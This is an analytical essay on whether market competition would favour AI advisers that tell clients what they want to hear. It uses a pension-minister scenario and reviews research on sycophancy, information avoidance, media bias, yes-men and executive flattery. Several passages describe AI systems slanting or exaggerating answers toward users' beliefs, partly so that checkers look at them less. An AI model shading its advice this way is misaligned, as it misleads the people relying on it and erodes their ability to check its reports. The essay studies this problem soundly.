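# Demand for agreeable advisers and whether markets select against AI that delivers bad news

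## The argument that a market for AI advisers would punish bad news

AI advisers are AI systems that people consult before making decisions. Most are general chatbots such as ChatGPT; others are specialised products built on the same models. People already ask them about investments, job searches, medical problems and legal matters, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Several companies compete for these customers, who can switch easily. One worry is that customers may prefer the adviser that agrees with them. Companies whose systems give unwelcome forecasts would then lose business to those whose systems give pleasant ones. This would happen most with questions about the distant future, because nobody would find out for years that a pleasant forecast was wrong.

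Suppose a minister has promised voters a more generous state pension. Before the bill goes to parliament, the minister's office asks two AI advisers from competing companies about the plan. According to both, the plan is popular and the pension fund can pay for it over the next ten years. Adviser A adds little beyond a sentence about demographic uncertainty near the end. Adviser B opens with a forecast that the fund will run out of money in twenty years, after which a later government will have to cut pensions or raise taxes sharply. Assume B's forecast is the better one. The office can pay for only one subscription, the election is next year, and the minister will have left office long before anyone can tell whether B was right.

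### The hope placed in AI advisers

Some writers on the long-run effects of AI expect the minister to keep adviser B. Their hope is that short-term thinking in government is partly a problem of information. Leaders neglect distant consequences because those consequences are vague, disputed and easy to ignore. A capable AI that tried to do what its principal wanted would make them specific and hard to miss. (The principal is the person or body that chooses an adviser, receives the advice and decides what to do.)

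The hope was partly a reply to a pessimistic argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that machine learning would widen the gap between goals that people can measure quickly and goals that they cannot. A system can get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but trial and error cannot help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether her election would bring about the society he wants. Christiano expected people to steer by proxies such as profit, reported crime and reported life satisfaction, and he expected these to diverge from what people cared about as the systems pursuing them grew stronger. In one of his examples, investors who hope to change the world end up "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact".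 In another, legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, while increasingly convincing narratives hide where things are heading.

Christiano was describing what happens if people fail at intent alignment, which is roughly the task of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. He thought success was more likely. The researcher Carl Shulman concluded in a comment on Christiano's post that people with fairly aligned AI would use it to build better aligned AI, and would "largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation".

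Shulman developed the idea for governments five years later, in an interview published as *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). His main example was COVID-19, where credible AI advisers could have shown politicians the harm each delay would do, including to their own chances of re-election: "Look, this stuff is going to happen; you're going to regret it." He added that a politician can cite trusted AI advice to deflect blame for a controversial decision. And if everyone can consult the same honest system, which he called HonestGPT, a politician who ignores its forecast looks worse to voters when things go wrong. If so, the minister gains little by cancelling adviser B, because the opposition and the newspapers can also ask about the pension fund.

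Tom Davidson, who also writes on AI risk, expressed the hope more bluntly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a response to a paper arguing that competition could cause humans to lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power. He wrote that leaders will presumably be able to have truthful AI if they want it, "and they will want it".

The minister wants a pension system that lasts, but also wants to hear that this plan provides one. An AI that tries to do what the minister wants could serve either wish, and solving intent alignment does not by itself determine which one a company trains its product to serve.

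Shulman and Davidson both recognised that people might prefer AI that tells them what they want to hear. Shulman told 80,000 Hours in an interview that when media outlets compete, people seem to prefer those that affirm their prejudices. He thought few would buy a service that advertised lies, but they might buy one that gave them a reason to exempt a cherished belief from ordinary standards of evidence. His best guess was still that AI would greatly improve public understanding. Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, most people use AI that is increasingly accurate wherever they can verify it but plays down future risks. A minority still want truthful systems and some companies serve them, but other companies deny that those systems are any more truthful.

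A separate objection is that even an honest adviser may not help the principal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2025 that giving people aligned AI representatives would mostly resolve the fear that people will lose their power. One reader's reply, *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, pointed to climate change, where governments have had detailed scientific warnings and have still done too little. That may well be right, but governments did receive the climate reports, whereas the worry about markets is that the warning may never reach the principal.

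### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Principals tend to choose advisers who agree with them.
2. They do so when the adviser is an AI system, and when the question concerns the long term.
3. Companies competing for these customers shape their AI to fit.
4. Neither experience, nor reputation, nor rival advisers correct the result.

Therefore honest long-term warnings lose market share.

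The argument gets from its premises to its conclusion through market selection. Advisers that customers prefer gain users and revenue, while the others lose them or change. This can happen without anyone intending a bad forecast. The company behind adviser A may only have noticed that customers renew more often after short, encouraging answers. Customers can also want accuracy, as long as their preference for agreement is strong enough to decide which subscription they keep.

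The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Company B could stay in business by selling to insurers or bond traders, who lose money on a wrong forecast, but for the pension plan, it matters whether ministers are also customers. If premise 4 were false, premises 1 to 3 could all be true and little harm would follow, because principals would suffer the consequences of their taste in advisers early enough to change it.

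### Agreeable advice and bad news

Agreeable advice departs from the adviser's best judgement by leaning towards what the principal already believes or hopes. This definition uses the adviser's judgement as the standard, rather than the truth, because an honest adviser can be wrong.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) gives an exact definition of sycophancy for advice that comes as a number. Let *t* be the signed distance from the user's prior estimate to the model's best estimate, and *r(t)* the signed distance from that prior to the model's answer. The answer is truthful if *r(t)* = *t*, sycophantic if |*r(t)*| < |*t*|, and exaggerated if |*r(t)*| > |*t*|. Suppose the minister expects the fund to last fifty years and the adviser's best estimate is twenty, so *t* is −30. An answer of thirty-five years is sycophantic because it moves only 15 years from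 the minister's estimate, while an answer of ten years moves 40 and is exaggerated. The definition accounts for what the user believes but not what they hope, so it would miss sycophancy toward a minister who privately fears a shortfall and wants to hear otherwise. It also needs a number, and adviser A's answer left one out rather than stating a false one.

Sycophancy is the usual word for agreeable behaviour in an AI system. It can appear in an answer's claims and arguments, or in its tone, as praise and validation. Researchers do not use the word consistently. Cheng and Reshidi cite a survey by Ye and colleagues in which experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem but disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that none of the measures it reviewed asked how people perceive the behaviour, and recommended plainer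 terms such as "agreeableness bias" when researchers have not asked about this. The ambiguity makes some results harder to interpret. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of 500 people who had tried three AI systems most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, but they may have liked its slanted content or only its warm manner.

An adviser can be warm and tactful without being sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes politeness, warmth, appropriate empathy and genuine agreement from its definition, and counts an answer as sycophantic only when the assistant gives up independent judgement to affirm the user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still criticise. Adviser B could praise the aim of the pension plan and explain the shortfall gently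 on page two, as long as the minister comes away knowing about the twenty years.

An adviser can also defer to the principal's values without giving agreeable advice. The minister may hold that today's pensioners deserve more even at some cost to later taxpayers. That is the minister's judgement to make, and an adviser can accept it and design the best plan within it without changing any forecast. The adviser gives agreeable advice if it lets the minister's priorities change its estimate of when the money runs out. Agreement can also be justified. If the fund is sound, a good adviser will confirm it, and an adviser that objected to every plan would be no more informative than one that approved every plan. Counting how often an adviser agrees therefore proves little without an independent estimate of how often it should agree.

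Bad news here means information that a principal's plan, belief or conduct is worse than the principal thinks. The twenty-year forecast qualifies. The remark that the minister ought to care more about the young does not, because it is an unwelcome opinion that no later event will prove right or wrong. A forecast that the opposition's pension scheme will collapse does not qualify either, because it concerns other people's plans, and the minister may enjoy reading it. Interest in grim headlines therefore isn't evidence that someone wants bad news in this sense.

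People can check the accuracy of long-term advice only years later, often after the person who received it has left the post. In a 2021 description quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Ajeya Cotra described a sycophant as someone who will do anything to make you "short-term happy", whatever the long-term consequences. The essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses an analogy in which a rich child must hire an adult to run the family company, with only an interview or a work trial to go on. Sycophants can do well in such a trial because the harm they cause comes later. An office often faces the same problem when it decides which AI subscription to renew.

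### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would be doubtful if principals with a free choice regularly kept advisers who had contradicted them, or paid more for accurate ones. Principals' claims to value candour are only weak evidence against it. The premise would also be weaker if principals chose agreeing advisers only because they took agreement as a sign of competence, since a good track record could then persuade them to choose an adviser who disagrees. A track record would do less to persuade someone motivated by belief confirmation, the wish to receive information that supports one's existing beliefs, regardless of its accuracy.

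The most direct evidence against premise 2 would be users who try both kinds of AI system and go back to the less agreeable one, especially when the stakes are high or the consequences distant. Conlon and Schwardmann provide some evidence of this kind. Participants in their experiment found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline version and, on weaker statistical evidence, were less willing to use it again. But the baseline chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be near users' "bliss point", the amount of validation users like best. If so, developers competing for users have no reason to make their models ever more flattering, and little reason to remove the flattery already there.

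Premise 3 is about companies, and it would fail if default models (those shipped with no added instruction to be more or less agreeable) stayed candid under stiff competition. It would also fail if companies regularly shipped the less flattering version of a model after A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to two versions, showed that the flattering one kept more users. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. This is evidence against companies competing to make their models more flattering, but the messages concerned immediate choices, such as how to divide up a portfolio, rather than the state of a fund in twenty years.

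The existence of sycophantic AI does not prove premise 3, because sycophancy can arise without any reward for agreement. In Cheng and Reshidi's mathematical model, a company wants users to believe that its AI is as reliable on their question as on the tasks it advertises. A less reliable AI has weaker evidence, so its honest estimates stay closer to what the user already thought, and users take bold answers as a sign of reliability. If users check all answers at the same rate, the company does best by having the AI exaggerate. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic, moving them closer to the user's belief to avoid scrutiny.

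This result also bears on premise 4. The main force that could make that premise false is reputational discipline, the pressure on an adviser to be accurate because customers will later see whether it was right. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, checking does hurt the less reliable adviser, but truthful reporting is never the company's best policy, and lopsided checking can produce the slant that checking is supposed to prevent. An office's checking is lopsided in this way if it sends adviser B's alarming forecast to the treasury for review but accepts adviser A's without review.

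Evidence against premise 4 would therefore have to show that customers check pleasant answers as carefully as unpleasant ones, drop an adviser after a comforting forecast fails, or hear the bad news from a rival in time to act on it. Shulman's HonestGPT depends on the last of these. But he doubted that feedback to politicians on the long-term effects of their policies would attract much private money, and looked instead to government programmes and to independent watchdogs that test the large companies' models for honesty.

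## Why a person would want an adviser who agrees

Watchdogs and honest rivals make it easier to find out which adviser was right, but how much that would help depends on why the client wanted agreement. Suppose adviser A tells a minister that a pension plan is sound, and adviser B says it is not. The minister might keep subscribing to A for any of three reasons. It may be pleasant to believe the plan is sound. The minister may sincerely think A is the better forecaster, because A reached the conclusion that had seemed most likely all along. Or the minister may privately suspect that B is right but still want A's report to show to the finance committee.

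### Beliefs that are pleasant in themselves

Economists have usually assumed that information is valuable only if it improves a decision. On this view, people can ignore information that doesn't help them, so nobody would turn down a free and accurate forecast without some strategic reason. Models of belief-based utility assume that people also get pleasure or pain from what they believe, before anything has happened.

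Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, worked out what follows if people hold whatever beliefs make them happiest on average over their lives. In the simplest version a person invests in one period and spends the proceeds in the next. Leaving out discounting, well-being is

*W* = ½ *Ê*[*u*] + ½ *E*[*u*].

*Ê*[*u*] is the utility the person looks forward to, calculated with their own, possibly optimistic, probabilities. *E*[*u*] is the utility they will get on average, calculated with the true probabilities. More optimistic beliefs raise the first term but lead to worse investments, which lowers the second.

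A small optimistic bias brings more pleasure than harm. It moves an investor only slightly away from the best investment, which loses them almost nothing, while the pleasure of anticipation grows in proportion to the bias from the start. If doubling the bias doubles the pleasure and quadruples the harm, some bias is always worth having, and the best amount is smaller where mistakes do more harm.

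Optimism about one's own position can mean pessimism about the world. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's numerical examples, a risky asset has a 75% chance of paying off well. At the equilibrium price, 78% of investors put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Neither group believes the true figure, and the second group is pessimistic about the asset because that makes their own bet look good.

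Experience does not necessarily correct such beliefs. Savers in the model overestimate their future income, spend too much early in life and are, on average, disappointed every year. They never discover the pattern because they see only one income at each age and blame a low one on bad luck. They become more realistic as the stakes rise, for instance when their income is risky and someone offers them insurance. But they do so because they would bear the losses themselves. Other people would bear a pension shortfall in twenty years, so very little would restrain the minister's optimism.

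However, the model does not quite explain why anyone would cancel adviser B. Brunnermeier and Parker's investors do not know that their beliefs are too optimistic, so they see no reason to avoid the truth. Someone who avoids a pessimistic adviser must at least suspect that the adviser would undermine their optimism.

People sometimes avoid information that they know exists, and would do so even if it were free. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) call this active avoidance and review the evidence on it in *Information Avoidance*. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid a test result for one herpes virus, and 16% did so for a second virus, which most of them considered more serious. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal condition, never take the genetic test, and they make life decisions much like those of people who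 have tested negative.

Still, most of Ganguly and Tasoff's participants did not pay to stay ignorant, and avoidance depends heavily on whether the news is useful. When Yaniv, Benador and Sagi asked people about a hypothetical genetic test, 33% to 47% wanted it if the disease had no treatment, compared with 80% to 93% if a treatment was available. This suggests that adviser B might keep more customers if its forecast came with a list of ways to close the gap.

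The best large-scale evidence that people avoid bad news comes from investors, because brokers record every login. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) studied the online accounts of American retirement savers in 2007 and 2008 and found that logins fell by 9.5% after market declines. Economists call this the ostrich effect. Savers who held only bonds logged in more when shares were down, which is hard to explain unless people look partly for pleasure. An earlier, much smaller study cited in the paper had mixed results.

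A saver who hears that the market has fallen may stay away from their own account to avoid finding out what happened to it. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, studied how investors attend to news they already have. Customers of a large British broker logged in more often when a share they had recently bought was up. Some who had looked on Saturday looked again on Sunday, although the figures could not have changed because the market was closed. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told investors how their most valuable holding had performed, then offered to pay them to answer questions about it. Investors whose share had gained were 20.8% more likely to accept. In a second experiment, doubling the payment made less difference than whether the share had gained or lost.

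So people may dislike dwelling on bad news as well as receiving it. A minister's staff who accepted the twenty-year forecast could still tire of an adviser that opened every answer with it. However, none of these studies had people choose between advisers, and an investor who puts off logging in does not necessarily want a broker that overstates the balance.

### Agreement as evidence of competence

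A person who cares only about the truth can also come to favour an adviser who agrees with them. *Media Bias And Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models this possibility using news outlets whose quality is unknown to their customers. When a report contradicts something a customer has good reason to believe, the customer may be wrong or the outlet may be poor, and a sensible customer gives some weight to both explanations.

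Suppose a minister is 70% sure that a pension fund is sound and has a new adviser of unknown quality. Good advisers read the evidence correctly 90% of the time and mediocre ones 60%, and the minister thinks the two kinds are equally likely. The probability that a good adviser will report that the fund is sound is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and for a mediocre one it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. By Bayes' rule, an adviser who agrees with the minister is good with probability 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.54), or 55%, while one who disagrees is good with probability 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.46), or 42.5%.

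The adviser's reputation falls for disagreeing even though the minister has reasoned correctly, and the surer the minister was beforehand, the further it falls. If the minister had been 90% sure, agreement would raise the chance that the adviser is good to 59% and disagreement would cut it to 30%. A minister with no opinion would learn nothing about the adviser from the answer.

Suppose a good adviser's evidence shows that the fund is unsound. Starting from the same 70% confidence that the fund is sound, it should now be 79% confident of a shortfall. If nobody will ever check, agreeing still earns it a better reputation, 55% rather than 42.5%. If the minister is certain to learn the truth, reputation depends only on accuracy. The probability that an adviser is good is then 60% if it turns out right and 20% if it turns out wrong, so an honest report earns an average reputation of about 52%,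 against 28% for agreement. With these numbers, honesty earns the better reputation on average once the chance of a check exceeds about 35%.

That calculation assumes that the minister takes every report at face value. The customers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model allow for the slant, but the outlets still slant their reports, and everyone can end up worse off. In Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", subordinates inside firms face a similar pressure.

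Gentzkow and Shapiro's model gives some reason for hope about markets. It predicts less bias when customers get independent evidence about what really happened. It also predicts that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, because one outlet's report helps expose another's errors. Their evidence from news markets was consistent with both predictions.

A later model by one of the same economists, in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024), is less encouraging. Its customers never learn the truth about any issue. They judge a source by comparing its reports on many issues with their own conclusions. Their reasoning is noisy and slightly biased, but they believe it is unbiased.

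The arithmetic is simple when people know how noisy their own reasoning is and do not track what their political side is supposed to think. Let *a* be the correlation between a person's own conclusions and the truth, and *b* the correlation between those conclusions and their side's position, which is itself unrelated to the truth. Let *α* and *β* be the same two quantities for a news source. The person's conclusions and the source's reports will then have a correlation of *aα* + *bβ*. Believing that *b* is zero, the person divides by *a* and takes the source's accuracy to be

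*α* + (*b*/*a*)*β*.

The mistake depends on *b*/*a*, so a small bias (*b*) leads to a large mistake when the person's own judgement (*a*) is weak. If *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the person gives a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.8 the trust it deserves, 0.8. But they give a partisan source with an accuracy of only 0.5 and a slant of 0.8 a trust of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so they prefer the partisan source.

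Reading more widely doesn't necessarily help. Gentzkow and colleagues show that people who see every source can end up as divided as people who see one, or more so, and that competition can make the sources more biased. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition can do good because customers sometimes have an outside standard to compare reports with, but that standard is missing here. A minister who judges advisers on pensions by how sensible they sound has much the same problem, and consulting six of them would not provide an outside standard.

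### Cover, ammunition and morale

Some people want agreeable advice for its effect on others. Shulman points out that a politician can cite trusted AI advice to deflect blame, and this applies to bad plans too. If the fund runs out of money, the minister can say that the best available system had approved the bill. Before the vote, the minister can use the same report to argue against the treasury. The report may also keep up the morale of the ministry staff who have to write the bill.

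The direct evidence on this motive is thinner, and much of it concerns people who prefer to have no information. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who avoids polling the members about management's first offer, because a leader who does not know that they would accept it can bargain harder. They also describe a speaker who avoids watching a recording of an earlier talk for fear of losing confidence. People who do not look into how a choice affects others also find it easier to choose selfishly. However, a minister who buys a report can show it to others, which is not possible for someone who only avoids information.

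People who gather arguments to persuade others may come to believe those arguments themselves. Babcock and colleagues had negotiators read the materials of a court case, and told some of them before reading and others afterwards whether they would act for the plaintiff or the defendant. All of them then predicted the judge's ruling and earned money for accuracy. Those who knew their side while reading made predictions more favourable to it, and they failed to settle more often. Golman and colleagues allow that this kind of bias might win a negotiator better terms when the two sides do settle. With the same bias, a minister who commissioned a report to persuade a committee would end up believing it too.

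In Roland Bénabou's model of groupthink, each member of a team enjoys looking forward to a project's success, and how much they enjoy it depends partly on what the others believe. Under some conditions, the whole team ignores warning signs. An adviser who pointed them out would spoil everyone's mood.

### When accuracy becomes cheaper to check

A public register could score each adviser's past forecasts on questions like the pension one. If the minister had favoured agreement only as a sign of competence, the register would remove that reason, and accurate advisers would quickly gain customers. In the worked example, disagreement from an adviser known to be good would lower the minister's confidence that the fund is sound from 70% to 21%.

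The register would do much less for a minister who enjoys believing in the plan. Brunnermeier and Parker expect beliefs to become more accurate when errors hurt the believer more, and easier checking does not make errors more harmful. The minister might not consult the register at all. Customers like this could still pay for accuracy on matters where a mistake would hurt them soon, and use a more soothing adviser for the rest.

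A minister who wants a report as protection from blame has to consider whether other people read the register. A report from an adviser that approves every plan would protect nobody once journalists could look up its record. The most useful adviser would be one with an excellent record that happened to agree this time, so the minister would have good reason to consult several such advisers in private and publish the most favourable answer. If records were easy to check, the worst flatterers would lose their clients, but committees would still see the most favourable of several honest reports rather than a typical one. A minister who wanted the report to keep up morale would prefer that nobody checked it.

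Agreement can be a sensible way to judge an adviser's competence, but an experiment by Scherer, Windschitl and Smith suggests that people also want it for other reasons. Participants predicted which of two artworks other students would prefer and chose which comments about the works to read in full. They favoured comments that supported their own pick. The preference was just as strong among participants who had seen no pictures and had merely chosen between the labels A and B, although a blind guess gives no grounds for thinking that a commenter who agrees is better informed. The stakes were trivial and participants were choosing comments rather than advisers, so the result provides little evidence of how strong the wish for agreement is when money or office depends on the answer. Experiments on the demand for news more directly separate that wish from the use of agreement to judge competence.

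### Customers who want pessimism

Commercial weather forecasts suggest that people don't simply want good news. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Forecasts from the government's National Weather Service did not share this bias. Silver's explanation was that viewers resent rain that nobody forecast, and treat an unexpectedly dry day as a bonus.

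Weather forecasts suggest that quick feedback doesn't always keep advisers accurate. Viewers find out the next day whether it rained, but the forecasts stay slanted because viewers remember one kind of error better than the other. An accurate 5% chance of rain would serve careful viewers better, since they could decide for themselves whether to carry an umbrella. The broadcaster seems to have judged that too few viewers assess forecasts this carefully. Checking is similarly lopsided in Cheng and Reshidi's model, but there it can pull answers towards what the user already believes.

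Brunnermeier and Parker's model would suggest that forecasts overstate the chance of sun, since a fine weekend is nice to look forward to. But the model leaves out disappointment. In other models that Golman and colleagues review, a bad outcome hurts more when a person expected a good one, so an adviser who lowers expectations can leave the customer happier. Lowering expectations works for rain because the disappointment would come within a day and the viewer would remember whose forecast it was. A minister would be out of office before the pension fund could disappoint anyone, so the weather example gives little reason to expect a market for gloomy pension forecasts.

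People are also more likely to click on negative headlines. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 headline variants that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. But clicking takes little effort and doesn't commit the reader to anything, and most grim headlines are not bad news about the reader's own plans.

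In an online experiment, Sunstein and colleagues gave people an estimate of how much the United States would warm by 2100, and later a second estimate that was either better or worse. People who believed strongly in climate change revised their own estimates more when the news was worse. People with little belief in it lowered their estimates after better news but did not change them after worse news. A desire for comfort alone doesn't explain why the believers responded more to the worse forecast. They seem to have given it more weight because it supported what they already thought. Being right may be satisfying, or an estimate that fits one's beliefs may look more credible.

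This kind of demand would give adviser B at least one eager customer, the opposition. The forecast that the fund will run out in twenty years annoys the minister, but it would please the opposition, which already thinks the pension bill is reckless. The warning would still circulate, but the minister would hear it mostly from political opponents, which would give the minister an easy reason to discount it.

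## Leaders and the advisers they keep

Ministers and chief executives were choosing between candid and agreeable advisers long before they could consult an AI, so their choices are a natural way to test whether people prefer advisers who agree with them. But those choices are hard to interpret. A leader whose advisers all seem to agree may have picked them for that reason. The advisers may instead have started with their own views and learned to keep quiet. Or they may still object, but the leader gives their objections so little weight that outsiders see no sign of them.

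The distinction matters because an AI adviser would not change all of these in the same way. An AI would not withhold bad news to protect its career, but the company selling it might still be anxious to please. A leader who picks agreeable people can also pick agreeable AI systems. A leader who discounts objections could keep subscribing to an honest AI without being influenced by it.

### Officials who learn what the minister thinks

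Subordinates can have good reason to conform even when the boss wants the truth. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed why with an economic model in which the boss cannot check their answers but need not be vain.

Suppose the minister asks an official how many years the pension fund will last. A good estimate takes work, which the minister would like to reward, but nobody will know the true answer for decades. The minister can only compare the estimate with their own rough impression. An official who has worked hard will usually give an estimate nearer the truth and so, on average, nearer that impression. If the minister pays more for estimates close to the impression, the official has a reason to work.

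The trouble starts when the official gets a hint of what the minister thinks. A simplified version of the model shows how far the report will bend. Let *S* be the official's own estimate and *H* the official's guess at the minister's impression. Let *s* be the variance of the error in the official's estimate, *b* the variance of the error in the minister's impression, and *h* the variance of the error in the official's guess about that impression. If these errors are independent and nobody knows anything else about the fund, the report that comes closest to the minister's impression on average is

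*S* + *k*(*H* − *S*), where *k* = (*s* + *b*)/(*s* + *b* + *h*).

An official who cared only about accuracy would also use the hint, since the minister may know something, but would give it a weight of only *s*/(*s* + *b* + *h*). Any weight above that is conformity. If the three variances are equal, the official's estimate is twenty years and the hint is fifty, then the official's best judgement is thirty years. The official nevertheless reports forty. If the official knows exactly what the minister thinks, *h* is zero and *k* is one. The official then reports fifty whatever the research found, and so has no reason to do any.

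The minister cannot easily correct for this, because the report mixes the official's findings with a guess about the minister's views, and the minister cannot tell how much of each it contains. A fixed salary would remove the official's incentive to shade the report, but it would also remove the incentive to work. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to avoid incentive pay for this kind of work, and that bosses will make more decisions themselves. Ewerhart and Schmitz replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honest reports. Such a contract could prevent conformity in principle, but few ministries pay their staff that way.

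Robin Hanson, an economist, raised a different objection in the blog post *Why Yes Men*. A boss in Prendergast's model ought to hide their opinion until the report is in, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. Hanson suggested that they may be displaying dominance, or that they may have bosses of their own, who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with them. A minister has a similar reason to let officials know which answer would be convenient, because the minister looks incompetent if the ministry's own forecast contradicts the bill and the press finds out. People who consult a chatbot also often reveal their opinion by the way they phrase the question.

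The best test of whether staff adapt to whoever judges them comes from local government in China. *Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with junior officials who each worked under two supervisors. It covered 3,785 officials in 788 townships, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary (2022). The researchers randomly chose one supervisor to give the evaluation that would count towards promotion, and told some officials which one at the start and others only at the end. Officials who knew who would judge them got better assessments from that supervisor than from the other one, while officials who did not know did better work. Since the supervisors were not told which of them had been chosen, the officials must have behaved differently towards them. This is good evidence that staff adapt,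 though officials can please a supervisor by running errands as well as by agreeing.

Even an adviser who largely shares the principal's goals may give slanted advice. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), the adviser wants what the principal wants, except that the adviser ignores what the principal would gain by rejecting every proposal. For example, an official may know which of several pension reforms is best but fear that the minister will drop the subject altogether. The official may then recommend a reform that looks good at first sight over a better one that would be harder to sell. The slanted advice can leave both of them worse off.

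### Whom chief executives ask when things go badly

Leaders can get agreement from people who do not work for them as well as from frightened staff. *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends* (McDonald and Westphal, 2003) surveyed the heads of 600 large firms about whom they ask for advice outside their own companies, and obtained usable data on 241. These executives had sought advice on strategy from managers at other firms about nine times in the previous year, and 74% of those conversations were with friends.

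Executives whose firms had a low market value relative to their book value sought more advice from friends and less from other people, but not noticeably more advice overall. The more an executive relied on friends, the less the firm then changed its mix of products and countries, especially if the firm was doing badly. Weak firms whose executives had relied on friends also tended to perform worse three or four years later.

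These executives seem to have wanted reassurance when they most needed a second opinion, though the pattern does not prove it. McDonald and Westphal did not record what the friends advised, but inferred from earlier research that friends tend to confirm each other's views. An executive in trouble might also prefer a friend because they trust a friend not to talk to the press. *Confirming behaviour* (2020), from Cambridge Judge Business School, reports a later study that found a similar pattern inside companies. When finances were poor, chief executives consulted internal advisers who were less likely to offer fresh insight.

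Leaders also decide who stays. Hadlock, Huang and colleagues, in *Protecting Your Friends*, found that division managers with connections to the chief executive were much less likely to leave and much more likely to be promoted. Their departures were unrelated to their divisions' performance, although they were relatively poor at rescuing a division in serious trouble. They seemed safest at firms with weak governance. A manager who keeps the job regardless of results has little reason to bring the chief executive unwelcome results, though having a connection to the chief executive is not the same as agreeing with them.

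Dictators have another reason to prefer less competent advisers, which is the risk of betrayal. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a ruler whose closest subordinate might join a plot. A competent subordinate is better at judging whether the plot would succeed, so a mediocre one is safer to keep. Weak and vulnerable rulers therefore give up the most competence, even though they have the most to fear from bad information.

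The ruler in this model does not dislike bad news and would want a brilliant adviser who could not betray him. An AI with nothing to gain from a coup might suit him well, if he trusted the company that supplied it. In that case, AI advisers would reduce the problem of selecting for loyalty. They would be less help to a chief executive who calls a friend to feel better.

### What flattery did to chief executives

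Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, tried to trace the consequences of agreement. In January 2001 they sent a survey to the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies, and 572 replied. After dropping those who left within three years and a few others, they had 451. To measure flattery, they also asked thousands of directors and managers who dealt with these executives how often in the past year they had complimented the executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight, and how often they had pointed out shared opinions that they did not completely share. The average respondent admitted to about three and a half exaggerated compliments.

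The researchers measured overconfidence by comparing executives' ratings of their own judgement with the ratings colleagues gave them. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident. When their firms did badly, overconfident executives changed strategy less over the next two years, and the firms tended to keep doing badly. At firms whose performance was at least one standard deviation below average, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery raised an executive's likelihood of dismissal by 64%.

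The researchers also asked how often colleagues had given the executive negative information about results, competitors or the firm's reputation. Executives who received a lot of flattery got just as much of this information as the others, but flattery was still associated with a failure to act on it. An AI adviser could have the same effect on the pension minister by stating the twenty-year forecast correctly and surrounding it with praise for the minister's grasp of pensions. That advice would pass any test that checked only for false or missing claims.

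I would be wrong, though, to treat the 64% as a measured effect of flattery.

Flattery was not assigned at random, and executives who expect deference may both attract it and cling to their plans. Park and colleagues controlled for earlier flattery, for a measure of narcissism and, in a smaller sample, for earlier overconfidence, and the pattern held. But it still relies on people's memories of compliments over a whole year, and the last link, from flattery to dismissal, is statistically the weakest. The percentage is also relative, so we cannot tell from it how many executives lost their jobs because of flattery.

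Walter Block, an economist who favours free markets, would expect those dismissals. He argued in his *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001) that firms run on flattery lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face no such check. The results on chief executives partly support him, but the check is slow. The study by Park and colleagues spanned six years, which is longer than many ministers stay in one post. They measured flattery at the start, strategy over the next two years, performance two years after that, and dismissals over a further two.

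### Advice that arrives and counts for little

A leader can also keep a candid adviser and ignore the advice. Psychologists measure this by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise. The weight they put on the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

It is zero for someone who ignores the advice and one for someone who adopts it completely.

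*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) used this measure to study power. In one experiment, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Those who wrote about having power gave advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. The group that wrote about having power was also more confident, although its first guesses had been no better.

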